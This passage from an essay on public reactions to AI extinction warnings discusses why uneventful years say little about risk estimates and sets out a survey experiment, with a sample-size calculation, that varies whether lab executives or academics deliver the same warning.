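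A tornado warning proves right or wrong within hours, but a warning about the next ten years can't be proved wrong until the ten years are up. Even if nothing has happened by then, the warning may not have been wrong. If the risk of extinction is 1% a year, each year has a 99% chance of passing without extinction, so a year without it should barely change anyone's mind about that estimate. People who count every quiet year as a false alarm are making a mistake, but the labs encourage it when they leave the probability or the deadline out of their warnings.

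Repetition can also have the opposite effect. Since the 1970s, psychologists have repeatedly found that people rate a statement as more likely to be true if they have seen it before. Public concern about extinction fell between 2023 and 2024 while the warnings continued, but only an experiment could show whether the warnings affected people's concern.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

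A good test would keep the words the same and change only the speaker. Researchers could do this without lying, because Altman, Bengio and Hinton all signed the same one-sentence statement in May 2023. At the time, Altman ran a lab, Bengio was an academic, and Hinton had just left Google. Researchers could use several names of each type so that the result didn't depend on one person's reputation. Another group would read the sentence with no name, and a comparison group would read about something unrelated.

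The sample would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* points between two groups, researchers need about

n = 16σ² / d²

people in each, where σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. If people's estimates of the risk have a standard deviation of 25 points and the researchers want to detect a difference of 3, they need about 1,100 people per group, or roughly 5,600 for five groups. Testing whether liberals and conservatives respond differently to the speakers, as Engagious suggests, would take about four times as many if that difference was also 3 points.

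Half of each group, chosen at random, could also read a short account of the Hugging Face attack. To test suspicion directly, the researchers could tell some readers of an executive's warning that AI companies are raising record sums from investors, and tell others that the companies face lawsuits and proposed bans, both of which are true. Everyone would then estimate the risk, say whether the speaker was sincere, and get a chance to send a real message to a legislator. The researchers would ask again a month later, after sending some participants a new warning every week.

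If the executives changed people's estimates as much as the academics did, their perceived motives would not be much of an obstacle. If the executives were less persuasive only among people who had just read about the fundraising, the likely cause would be suspicion that the warning was a sales pitch. And if only the account of the attack changed people's estimates, a lab that wanted the public to take the danger seriously would do better to publish detailed records of its failures than to issue another warning.
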